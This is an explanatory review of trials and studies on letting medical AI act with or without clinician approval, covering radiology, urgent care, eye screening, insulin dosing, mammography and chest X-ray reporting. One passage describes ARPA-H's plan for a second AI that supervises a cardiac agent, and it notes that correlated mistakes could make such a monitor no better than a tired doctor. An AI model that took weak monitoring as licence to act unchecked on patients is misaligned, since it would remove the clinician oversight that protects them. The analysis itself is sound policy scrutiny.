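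Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists through companies that provide remote readings. The radiologists examined past chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, the image with the patient's clinical history, and the image with both. The researchers judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these diseases have no definitive test.

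The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their average accuracy, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did move their answers toward the AI's. Seeing its estimates improved their readings when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. The radiologists' first mistake was to give the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, which the researchers call automation neglect. This alone would only have reduced the AI's benefit, because good evidence improves a decision even when it is undervalued. The damage came from a second mistake, which was treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks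 pneumonia is slightly more likely than not. The AI gives a similar estimate based on the same shadow, but the radiologist counts it as separate evidence and becomes overconfident.

These averages don't rule out automation bias in particular radiologists or on particular images, and a tired doctor clicking through 80 renewals may behave differently from a paid participant in an experiment. But the averages do suggest that a hospital should find out whether its reviewers trust the AI too much or too little before trying to correct them. Training that warns clinicians not to trust the AI would help those who accept its errors but make matters worse for those who already undervalue it.

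Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each image, given these mistakes and the cost of radiologists' time. The best arrangement sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to the assisted radiologist. The experiment therefore supports letting AI read some images alone, but not all, in radiology, the specialty that Emanuel and colleagues set aside.

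The radiologists' remaining advantage came partly from the clinical history, which the AI in the experiment did not use. That system was first described in 2019, and a current model can read a patient's notes as well as an image. This could shrink the group of cases that need a radiologist, but measuring by how much would require repeating the experiment with such a model.

Emanuel and colleagues expect reviewers to become less useful for two more reasons, distrust and deskilling. About 75% of studies on distrust found that people tend to reject advice from algorithms, and experts do so most. On deskilling, both Medical Economics and a team running a trial in Kenya cite a 2025 multi-hospital study in which endoscopists appeared to get worse at colonoscopy after working with AI. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period might explain the decline.

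Deskilling is an argument both for and against letting AI act alone. It makes clinicians' approval a weaker safeguard, but a system that acts alone would give them even less practice for the escalated cases they would still have to handle. Emanuel acknowledged in the interview with Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI when a cyberattack or power cut takes the computers down.

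### Real patients in virtual urgent care

Most of these experiments used written or archived cases. A 2025 study in the Annals of Internal Medicine instead used real visits to a virtual urgent care service, with software from the company K Health. Patients spent around five minutes answering about 25 questions in an app. The AI combined the answers with their medical records and, when its confidence was high enough, recommended a diagnosis and treatment. A physician who had access to the recommendation then saw the patient by video and decided what to do.

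According to Shahriar in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, the researchers started with 1,023 visits and kept the 733 that involved common complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary symptoms. They dropped 94 with incomplete records. Of the remaining 639, they excluded 133 (21%) because the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. They also removed 45 visits that a physician had not handled, which left 461.

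The AI and the physician agreed completely in 262 of 461 cases. Experienced physicians rated the other 199 cases and a sample of the 262. They judged the AI's recommendations optimal or reasonable in 86% of cases and the physicians' decisions in 79%. Where the two disagreed, the raters found the physician's decision inadequate or potentially harmful in 71 cases and the AI's recommendation in 40.

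Emanuel and Baker-Butler consider this study some of their best evidence, because the physicians could see the AI's advice and still did worse. Their reply to Wachter, which appears in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), presents it as proof that AI can beat a physician in the loop on more than tidy written cases. But if the physicians often didn't read the advice, the study mostly compares AI with doctors working alone.

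The ratings also have serious weaknesses. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, eight authors worked for K Health, and the company took part in the rating. In 114 of the 199 disputed cases, the first two raters differed so much that a third was needed. With that much disagreement, the ratings can't give a precise error rate for either the AI or the clinicians. Nobody followed the patients to see who recovered.

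Leaving out the 21% of cases without a recommendation makes the comparison with doctors unfair, since a physician cannot decline every fifth patient. It is reasonable for judging autonomy with escalation, because an autonomous service would also pass those patients to a doctor. The low-confidence cases still limit how much work the AI could take over. Of the original 1,023 visits, only 506, just under half, were common complaints with complete records on which the AI was confident. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic, since this service was for simple problems.

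### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses AI models to work through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests as a doctor would. The company announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) that the system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 American and British doctors got 19.9% right. But these doctors were generalists working without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, which they would normally consult on such cases.

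The version that Microsoft published in Science in October 2026 gave the doctors a fairer test. On the very hard journal cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. The second result matters more for the clinician shortage, because journals choose cases that are unusual, and a family doctor would refer most of them to a specialist.

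Both sets of cases were simulations, in which every question gets an answer and every test result is correct and available. An earlier study used real emergency department records. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the first notes on 76 patients in Boston. The model reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians. This lead is smaller, about nine patients over the better physician, and both the model and the physicians worked from notes someone else had taken.

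| Experiment | Clinicians alone | AI alone | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, reasoning score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| K Health urgent care, optimal or reasonable decisions | no figure | 86% | 79%, if physicians read the AI's advice |
| MAI-DxO, very hard cases diagnosed | 36% | 83% | no figure |
| MAI-DxO, typical emergency cases diagnosed | 47% | 80% | no figure |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases diagnosed | 55% and 50% | 67% | no figure |

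The experiments in the last three rows show that AI can diagnose better than doctors, which is the premise of the JAMA essay's argument. They didn't test the essay's conclusion that a doctor who reviews the AI's answer makes it worse.

Some of the evidence is also out of date. Emanuel and colleagues dismiss an unfavorable meta-analysis of 83 studies because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT, but epocrates points out that several models in their favorable studies are outdated too, including GPT-4. Newer models are much stronger, so old studies probably understate what AI can do alone. This makes the essay's forecast more plausible, but it doesn't justify discounting mainly the unfavorable studies because of their age.

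### The Kenyan trial

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in richer countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of training provide much of the primary care. In a randomized trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI could help these officers (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

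The tool, called AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read what the clinical officer typed into the medical record and commented automatically, with a red alert for anything it classified as a harmful mistake. The officer could accept, change or ignore the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) gives the example of a red alert that led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

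An earlier study of almost the same tool, covering about 40,000 visits at the same network of clinics, gave good reason to expect a benefit. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025).

In the trial, experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that officers with the tool kept better records. Their odds of making an appropriate diagnosis and of choosing an appropriate treatment plan were both about 70% higher. But the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to 1 caused. They concluded that any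 benefit is probably modest.

Several features of the trial made a benefit hard to detect. Few patients had a treatment failure, so there were few for the tool to prevent. The clinics already audited their care, and officers with and without the tool worked side by side and may have shared ideas. Many common infections also get better whatever the clinician prescribes, and mistakes in treating high blood pressure can take years to cause harm, far longer than the trial's 14-day window.

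Another possible explanation is that the officers discarded a lot of good advice, much as the radiologists did. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92%. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4%.

The trial had no group in which the AI made the decisions, so it can't show whether the AI would have reduced treatment failures by acting alone, as a supporter of autonomy could argue. The experts also judged 4.2% of the red-alert advice unsafe or inappropriate, and all of that advice would have reached patients in an autonomous system. The officers may also sometimes have had practical reasons to refuse good advice, such as a patient who couldn't afford the recommended test.

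The tool didn't save clinician time either. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, though consultations with AI were slightly longer overall. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the full cost of running such a tool would be higher.

### The case against the JAMA essay

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* argues that the Kenyan trial shows a flaw in the JAMA essay's evidence. Most of the studies that favor AI measure processes, such as following a guideline, rather than outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers, and many use simulated patients. Decades of work on improving hospital care have taught researchers to distinguish processes from outcomes, since some processes improve outcomes and others make little difference. Ranji wants comparisons of outcomes, safety and patients'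 experience in real clinics before AI replaces either clinicians or teams of clinicians and AI.

The objection is sound, but it also applies to having clinicians approve AI output, because better processes don't prove that either arrangement is good for patients. Few hospitals have evidence that having a doctor approve each AI output improves outcomes. In the Kenyan trial, AI with a clinician in the loop did not reduce treatment failure.

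Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, commented that none of the studies took place in real-world medicine, so the claim that AI will outperform doctors "remains unproven." He overstates this slightly, since the K Health study used real visits. But a physician made every decision in those visits, so that study too shows only what the AI recommended, not what would have happened to patients if the AI had acted.

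Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when given a clear set of facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. He doubts that patients can supply those facts, citing an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when members of the public described a case than when it received the written version. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing someone else's illness from a script. They think a real patient would not reduce "the worst headache of my life" to a bad headache, as one participant did. They cite AMIE, which expert physicians rated favorably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of simulated consultations, compared with 50% for human doctors. But those patients were actors who also worked from a script, so neither study shows how well AI interviews real patients.

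Wachter also thinks patients value much of what doctors do besides diagnosing and treating them. He compares doctors to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a doctor in charge of decisions that AI makes better than doctors do would kill people. The two positions are compatible if the roles can be separated, with AI choosing the treatment and a doctor or nurse explaining it, as Price suggests. This arrangement would save less clinician time than removing clinicians from the visit altogether.

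Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations. He told Southwick that regulation, liability and payment hold such trials back. Nobody has settled who would pay for care that no clinician delivers or who would be responsible for its mistakes, so hospitals have more reason to avoid a trial than to run one. Baker-Butler said that health system leaders are avoiding the issue and that the essay was meant to make them prepare.

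Missing rules explain part of the gap, because they make it hard to let software treat patients by itself. But hospitals that already run AI with a clinician in the loop could still compare the AI's unedited drafts with the clinicians' final decisions, which would test directly whether reviewers improve its work.

Trials that measure deaths or hospital admissions would be difficult under any rules. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a primary care trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. Trials are much easier for tasks with results that anyone can measure within weeks, such as controlling blood pressure or blood sugar. Researchers have already let software decide how to adjust insulin doses.

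## Clinical trials in which software made the decision

In the experiments described so far, a clinician made every decision that affected a real patient. But in each of the trials of eye screening, insulin dosing and breast screening, software made at least one decision without anyone's approval: whether a person with diabetes needed an eye specialist, how much insulin to inject, or whether a second radiologist should look at a mammogram.

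### Eye screening without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before a person notices, and treatment works best early. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic check for this damage with its own staff. Its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

An operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, which provides the sharpest vision. An algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs show the right area and are clear enough to grade. If they aren't, the operator has up to three attempts, then widens the patient's pupils with drops and has up to three more. A second algorithm then grades the photographs. It has separate detectors for the signs that eye doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in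 the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines their outputs into a single result. Patients are referred to a specialist if the software finds more than mild disease or if their photographs never pass the quality check. The others come back in 12 months to be tested again.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which led to the FDA's 2018 authorization, enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Of the 819 people with usable results from both the software and the reference examination, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them, including all 16 with the most advanced form. The software's maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

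The researchers had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and hoped for 85%. The software passed with a measured sensitivity of 87.2%, but the plausible range was 81.8% to 91.2%, so its true sensitivity could be a little below 85%. A nearly identical version had scored 97% on a laboratory collection of images. Much of the difference probably comes from the trial's reference standard, which included photographs of a wider area of the retina than the images the software analyzed.

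The software also looks for only one disease. It cleared 6 people who had a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, some of whom a specialist might have wanted to follow up. Unless someone reads the photographs of cleared patients, nobody will discover what the software missed. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes this as a trade-off of autonomous readers, which gain speed and reach but lose the steady feedback that clinicians' corrections provide.

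### More patients per specialist in Bangladesh

Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) tested the shortage argument directly in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. The trial took place at an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, where patients arrive without appointments and far more people want care than the specialists can see. The researchers randomly assigned 105 clinic days to be either ordinary days or AI days. Eligible patients with diabetes had the AI examination on every day. On ordinary days they all then saw a specialist, whatever the result, while on AI days those the software cleared went home without seeing one.

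| Patients with diabetes | AI days | Ordinary days |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic days | 51 | 54 |
| Hours worked by specialists | 763 | 819 |
| Patients seen by a specialist | 858 | 920 |
| Patients seen by a specialist, per hour | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Patients whose visit ended with the AI | 331 | 0 |
| Completed visits per specialist hour, averaged over days | 1.59 | 1.14 |

Completed visits per specialist hour were 40% higher on AI days. Specialists saw 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both AI and ordinary days, so the whole gain came from the 331 people who never needed to see them. Other patients took those places, mostly people the software isn't designed to examine, such as those with symptoms or known eye disease. The clinic handled 695 such patients with diabetes on AI days and 421 on ordinary days.

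For comparison, the largest study of AI scribes found that they were associated with 1.7% more visits. The Bangladeshi result is the best evidence in this debate that removing the clinician from a decision can help scarce clinicians see more patients. It also confirms that the cases left to clinicians are harder. Among trial participants who saw a specialist, the average severity score was 2.80 on AI days and 1.06 on ordinary days.

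The 40% figure favors the AI because it counts a check for one disease as equal to a visit in which a specialist also measures eye pressure and examines the front of the eye. It also leaves out the general eye examination that the researchers advised cleared patients to book in three months as a precaution. When the researchers included patients without diabetes, the gain fell to about 20%. The clinic didn't schedule more treatments for diabetic eye disease on AI days, so the trial shows that the clinic saw more patients, but not that more of them kept their sight.

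The trial involved only three specialists at one hospital, and its lead author is affiliated with the company that makes the software. The long queue also mattered, because another patient was always ready to fill a free place. In a clinic that runs on appointments, somebody would have to offer the freed time to new patients.

### Screening young people on the spot

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* tested whether the software gets more people screened. The trial randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes center in Baltimore. One group had the AI examination, which takes five to ten minutes, during their visit. The other received a referral to an eye clinic, a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered and a handout on how to arrange it. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared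 with 22% of the referral group within six months.

Most of that difference probably comes from having a camera in the diabetes clinic. If staff had sent the same photographs to a human grader, nearly everyone would have completed that examination too. The software's advantage is that patients learn the result before going home, which raised attendance at follow-up in the Rwandan trial. Follow-up can also improve when AI only assists human graders. In a US study included in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, 35.5% of patients in the AI-assisted group attended follow-up within three months, compared with 12% of the comparison group.

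The Baltimore trial saved no specialist time on reading, because a retina specialist also read every photograph. The researchers wanted this safeguard because the FDA has not cleared the software for people under 22. Compared with the specialist's readings, the software missed no cases of disease, but its specificity was only 78.9%, against 90.7% in the adult trial. This implies that about 15 of the 25 young people it flagged had no disease. A children's clinic that relied on it would close the gap in screening but send many healthy children to eye specialists.

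### A voice assistant that adjusted insulin

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject a long-acting insulin once a day. The right dose varies from person to person, so someone has to raise each patient's dose in small steps until their blood sugar before breakfast reaches a target. Clinicians usually make these changes at appointments three to six months apart, and many patients never reach an effective dose.

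Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, gave 16 patients at Stanford University clinics a smart speaker that adjusted their insulin dose at home. Each patient's clinician first chose a starting dose, a target range and rules for changing the dose. The patient then spent about two minutes a day telling the speaker their latest blood sugar reading and how much insulin they had taken, and the software told them what dose to take next. Clinicians could watch the readings online but did not approve individual changes. Another 16 patients received usual care, with a speaker that only reminded them to fill in a log.

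Patients using the voice assistant took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose. In the other group, fewer than half had reached it when the trial ended after 56 days. By then, 13 of the 16 patients using the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 without it. Mildly low blood sugar occurred 11 times in the assistant group and 10 times in the other group. The software responded to the episodes in its group by reducing the dose. Neither group had a severe episode.

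The likely reason is that the software changed each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, while clinicians changed it 1.6 times. This fits Testa's explanation of why high blood pressure takes months to control. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes clinician 1.3 times on average, so in this trial the software provided more care without reducing clinician time.

The trial had only 32 patients, far too few to detect a rare but dangerous error. If one patient in ten had a severe episode of low blood sugar over eight weeks, a group of 16 would still have about an 18% chance of seeing none. The patients reported nearly all the data themselves, and everyone knew which group they were in. Blood sugar also got worse in the usual-care group, which may have exaggerated the benefit. The trial did not compare the assistant with a nurse who phoned patients every few days and followed the same rules, or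 with patients who adjusted their own dose from a printed chart, an approach that earlier studies had found safe and effective.

In this trial, the AI held the conversation, while fixed rules based on medical guidelines set the dose. Nayak and colleagues state that they did not design the technology to let AI decide doses independently. The trial is good evidence that a clinician can approve a set of rules once instead of approving every dose, but it doesn't show that a language model would choose doses well. The JAMA essay by Emanuel and colleagues reads too much into the trial by using it, according to Medical Economics, as evidence that AI can manage chronic disease better than doctors.

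### Pumps that dose by themselves

People with type 1 diabetes already use closed-loop insulin systems, in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts where the level is heading, and a pump delivers more or less insulin in response. The FDA approved the first in 2016, and they are now an ordinary treatment. A system that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. That is too many for a clinician to approve, so the clinician chooses the settings and reviews the records at appointments.

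The patient still does part of the work. With most of these pumps, users enter the carbohydrates in each meal, and they respond to alarms and can switch the automation off. The pump also limits how much insulin it will give. Many of the algorithms come from conventional control engineering, like a thermostat's, and involve no machine learning. Closed-loop pumps show that patients and regulators will accept automated dosing of a dangerous drug when a sensor measures the effect of each dose within hours, but they provide little evidence about AI that has to interpret symptoms.

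*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of a calculator that learned from each user's past meals and adjusted its advice on how much insulin to inject. Among the 33 people analyzed, it controlled blood sugar no better than an ordinary calculator. Users accepted 78.7% of its recommendations, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, so their overrides may have hidden a benefit, as clinicians' overrides can.

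### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports on the MASAI trial, which tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed only one reader. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

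The interim results covered about 80,000 women. Radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 compared with 83,231). This figure doesn't measure time, and the time saved would be smaller if radiologists spent longer on each scan when they had AI marks to consider. Radiologists recalled slightly more women for further tests in the AI group, 861 compared with 817.

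The full results, from about 106,000 women, appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The rate per 1,000 women was 1.55 with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant.

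MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. It therefore didn't need to show a reduction in interval cancers. The results only had to rule out an increase of more than 20%, the margin the researchers had chosen beforehand. They were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI-supported screening passed fairly narrowly. If the trial had found the same 12% reduction in half as many women, the plausible range would have extended to about a third more interval cancers, and AI-supported screening would have failed.

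Non-inferiority trials suit the shortage argument because a method that frees clinicians doesn't also have to be more accurate. But the choice of margin is a value judgment. A 20% increase in interval cancers would have meant about 35 more per 100,000 women screened, and we can't determine statistically whether 44% fewer readings would be worth that. Showing non-inferiority also means little if the comparator is poor. MASAI's result is more impressive because its comparator, two radiologists reading every scan, is demanding.

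The higher sensitivity helps patients only if the extra cancers would have caused harm. Screening can also find tumors that would never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thought the benefit was probably real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This evidence is not conclusive, since some small invasive tumors also grow too slowly to cause harm. Finding out whether fewer women die would require much longer follow-up.

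### How far the middle course can go

MASAI falls between full clinician review and none. The AI decided that most women's scans didn't need a second reader, and nobody checked that decision case by case. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the AI could not clear a woman on its own. If it wrongly gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist still had a chance to find it.

The same safeguard limits how much reading AI can save. In MASAI, the ordinary arrangement took 2.08 readings per woman and the AI-supported one took 1.16, a reduction of 44%. As long as every scan needs one human reading, the reduction can't exceed about 52%, so a better AI could add little. Any large further saving would require letting software clear some scans alone.

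*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives an idea of how many cancers software would miss if it cleared scans alone. Researchers used an AI to score past mammograms from 1 to 10, including those of 949 women whose cancer radiologists had detected at screening. If software alone had cleared the scans with the lowest score, it would have spared radiologists more than a fifth of the scans in the sample and missed 3 of the 949 cancers (0.3%). If it had cleared every scan that scored below 10, it would have missed 69 (7.3%). Another 23 women with the lowest score developed interval cancers (cancers found between screenings), but radiologists hadn't detected those at screening either.

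So a reasonable next step might be to let AI clear only the scans it rates as lowest risk. The Norwegian figures come from old scans in a sample with an unusually high share of cancers, and they can't show how radiologists would behave if they read only the riskier scans. But they do suggest that the choice between using one radiologist and none can depend on the scan.

### ADVOCATE and autonomous heart care

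The US government is now funding a much more ambitious attempt. In January 2026, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research, announced a program called ADVOCATE. It aims to produce an AI agent that can arrange appointments, give advice on diet and physical therapy, and write and modify prescriptions, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). The agent would look after people with heart failure or a previous heart attack between clinic visits, in a country where nearly half of counties have no cardiologist.

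ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), makes almost the same argument as Kapoor, that a more autonomous agent is likely to have a greater impact because the clinician shortage is getting worse. The agency wants to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve AI output before it affects care. A clinician would prescribe the agent to a patient, and the agent could then change drugs on its own for conditions such as high blood pressure and heart failure. Hospitals would still require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations.

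A second AI would supervise the first by estimating the risk and uncertainty of each proposed action, then either letting the action proceed or sending it to a clinician. If the first AI's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor could also put it into a safe mode. This might solve the problem of reviewers who run out of time or attention. But if the two AIs have learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes, and the supervisor's approval would then be no better evidence that an action is correct than a tired doctor's approval.

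ARPA-H has since chosen the teams and committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million program. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are building competing versions of the heart agent, and Stanford University is building the supervisor. Duke University and the health system Kaiser Permanente will test them in clinics, and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University will evaluate the results independently.

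At least two of the three companies don't plan to let a language model make clinical decisions alone. At Atman Health (2026), whose backers include Vinod Khosla's investment firm, language models will read records and talk to patients, while a separate program applies criteria written by cardiologists. Updoc will check every action its AI proposes against approved protocols before carrying it out. Both designs are closer to the software in the insulin trial than to the unconstrained AI doctor in the JAMA essay.

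The program's tests get harder in stages. In the first year, the agent must be non-inferior to cardiologists on artificial patient data, with a serious error rate below 5%. In the second year, it must meet the same standard with simulated patients, and the error limit falls to 3%. In the final 15 months, health systems will randomly assign real patients to the agent or to usual care and compare hospital admissions, deaths and serious adverse events. Ranji and Topol found that the case for autonomous AI lacked this kind of evidence.

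An error limit of 3% would be far too high if it applied to every treatment decision. An agent that made ten decisions a year for each patient, with a 3% chance of a serious error each time, would make a serious error for about a quarter of its patients each year. The supervisory agent should stop some of these errors, and cardiologists make serious errors too. The limit makes more sense as a threshold for further testing than as a standard for routine care.

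The timetable is more worrying because the companies must apply for FDA authorization within 24 months of receiving their contracts, which is about when the randomized comparison with usual care is due to start. Unless the FDA waits for the results of that comparison, it will have to judge the agent largely on simulations and smaller studies.

### Why one success doesn't license another

The record of eye screening suggests that autonomy has to be justified for each product and use, since even small changes to the same task can alter the results. Specificity, for example, was lower in young people than in adults. When the company paired its software with the handheld camera, which took one photograph of each eye instead of two, Abràmoff and colleagues ran a new trial at eight clinics instead of relying on the old one. Success with one product also doesn't show that a rival product works.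 *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with more than 1,200 patients, that AEYE Health carried out on its own autonomous system for the same disease.

Larger differences between tasks matter more. The eye software answers one question from photographs that contain nearly all the necessary information. The insulin assistant adjusted one drug toward one blood sugar target, and each morning's reading showed whether the last change had worked. Treating heart failure can involve several drugs that affect blood pressure, potassium and the kidneys at once, and a patient's breathlessness might come from the heart, the lungs or a missed tablet. Success at the simpler tasks shows that software can act alone when the limits are clear, but gives little indication of how often it would misjudge a breathless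 patient. For the same reason, none of these trials settles whether software should renew lisinopril.

If every product and every update needed a full trial, patients without a doctor would wait longer. Participants at the PHTI workshop discussed a compromise. A company would prove once that its method of adjusting blood pressure drugs is safe, and later products that used the same method would only have to show that they conformed to it. This seems sensible for an updated model doing the same job, but it would be risky to extend it to a new drug or a sicker group of patients.

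Updates are already a practical problem. MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI, and a newer version existed by the time the full results appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two on past Norwegian mammograms and found that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%. Researchers could check this without involving patients because an old mammogram stays the same whichever version reads it. They can't test a heart failure agent as easily. If a new version would have chosen a different dose in March, the patient's April readings would have been different too, and no record shows what they would have been.

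## Autonomous image reading in routine care

Regulators have cleared a few autonomous image readers for use in ordinary hospitals and clinics. The best documented are ChestLink for chest X-rays and DERM for skin lesions, both certified in Europe, and the US systems that screen for diabetic eye disease.

### ChestLink and the easiest chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European certification in March 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. It accepts only X-rays of standing adults, taken with the beam passing from back to front. The software writes a normal report only when its confidence that the film is normal is very high, and sends every other film to a radiologist. Oxipit set this threshold so high that misses are rare, but the software also sends most normal films to radiologists, who therefore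 still do most of the reading.

Some accounts of ChestLink's performance have mixed up the figures. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, says that ChestLink had 99.9% sensitivity and reported 36.4% of normal films, citing a Danish study for both. That study reported neither result, and the 36.4% comes from Finland.

The Danish study *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested ChestLink on the films of 1,529 adults from four hospitals. Three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the films abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink cleared 130 films, 10 of them wrongly, which gave it a sensitivity of 99.1% for abnormal films. It missed one of the 617 films with critical findings. The 120 films it cleared correctly made up 28% of the normal films, but only 7.8% of all films.

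The hospitals' own radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for abnormal films and 93.5% for critical ones. ChestLink missed far fewer, but it escalated more than nine films in ten, and a radiologist who escalated that many would also miss very few.

The Finnish study has a higher sensitivity partly because of how it defined a miss. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-rays with No Significant Findings*, ran ChestLink on 9,579 primary care films from the city of Oulu, and it cleared 1,701. Radiologists had originally reported something abnormal in 156 of these. Counting all 156 as misses would make the sensitivity about 97%. Two radiologists then reviewed the 156 and decided that 147 showed only unimportant findings, such as a healed rib fracture. That left nine misses and a sensitivity of 99.8%.

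Most of those 147 decisions were probably reasonable, since a healed fracture rarely changes treatment. But the researchers also dismissed findings visible only from the side, because the software could not yet read side views. They relied on the original reports for nearly all the films that the software and the first radiologist had both marked normal. They had no CT scans or follow-up to reveal anything both had missed. One of the five authors worked for Oxipit.

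AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger British study that compared ChestLink with 82,761 existing reports. The software cleared about 12% of the films as normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of those films, and the researchers considered 15 of these disagreements clinically significant.

The table applies each study's results to a department that reads 100,000 films a year, assuming that a radiologist spends two minutes on each.

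| Study | Films cleared | Radiologist hours saved | Cleared films with an abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Danish hospitals | 8,500 | 280 | 650, including 65 critical |
| AuntMinnie, British hospitals | 12,000 | 400 | 510, including 18 clinically significant |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues, Finnish primary care | 17,800 | 590 | 1,630 by the original reports, 94 after the second look |

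Reading all 100,000 films would take about 3,300 hours, slightly less than the yearly work of two full-time radiologists at 1,800 hours each. ChestLink would save between a sixth and a third of one radiologist's yearly hours. The saving is probably smaller, because an obviously normal film takes less time to read than an average one. The figure of 65 critical misses is very uncertain because it is based on a single film.

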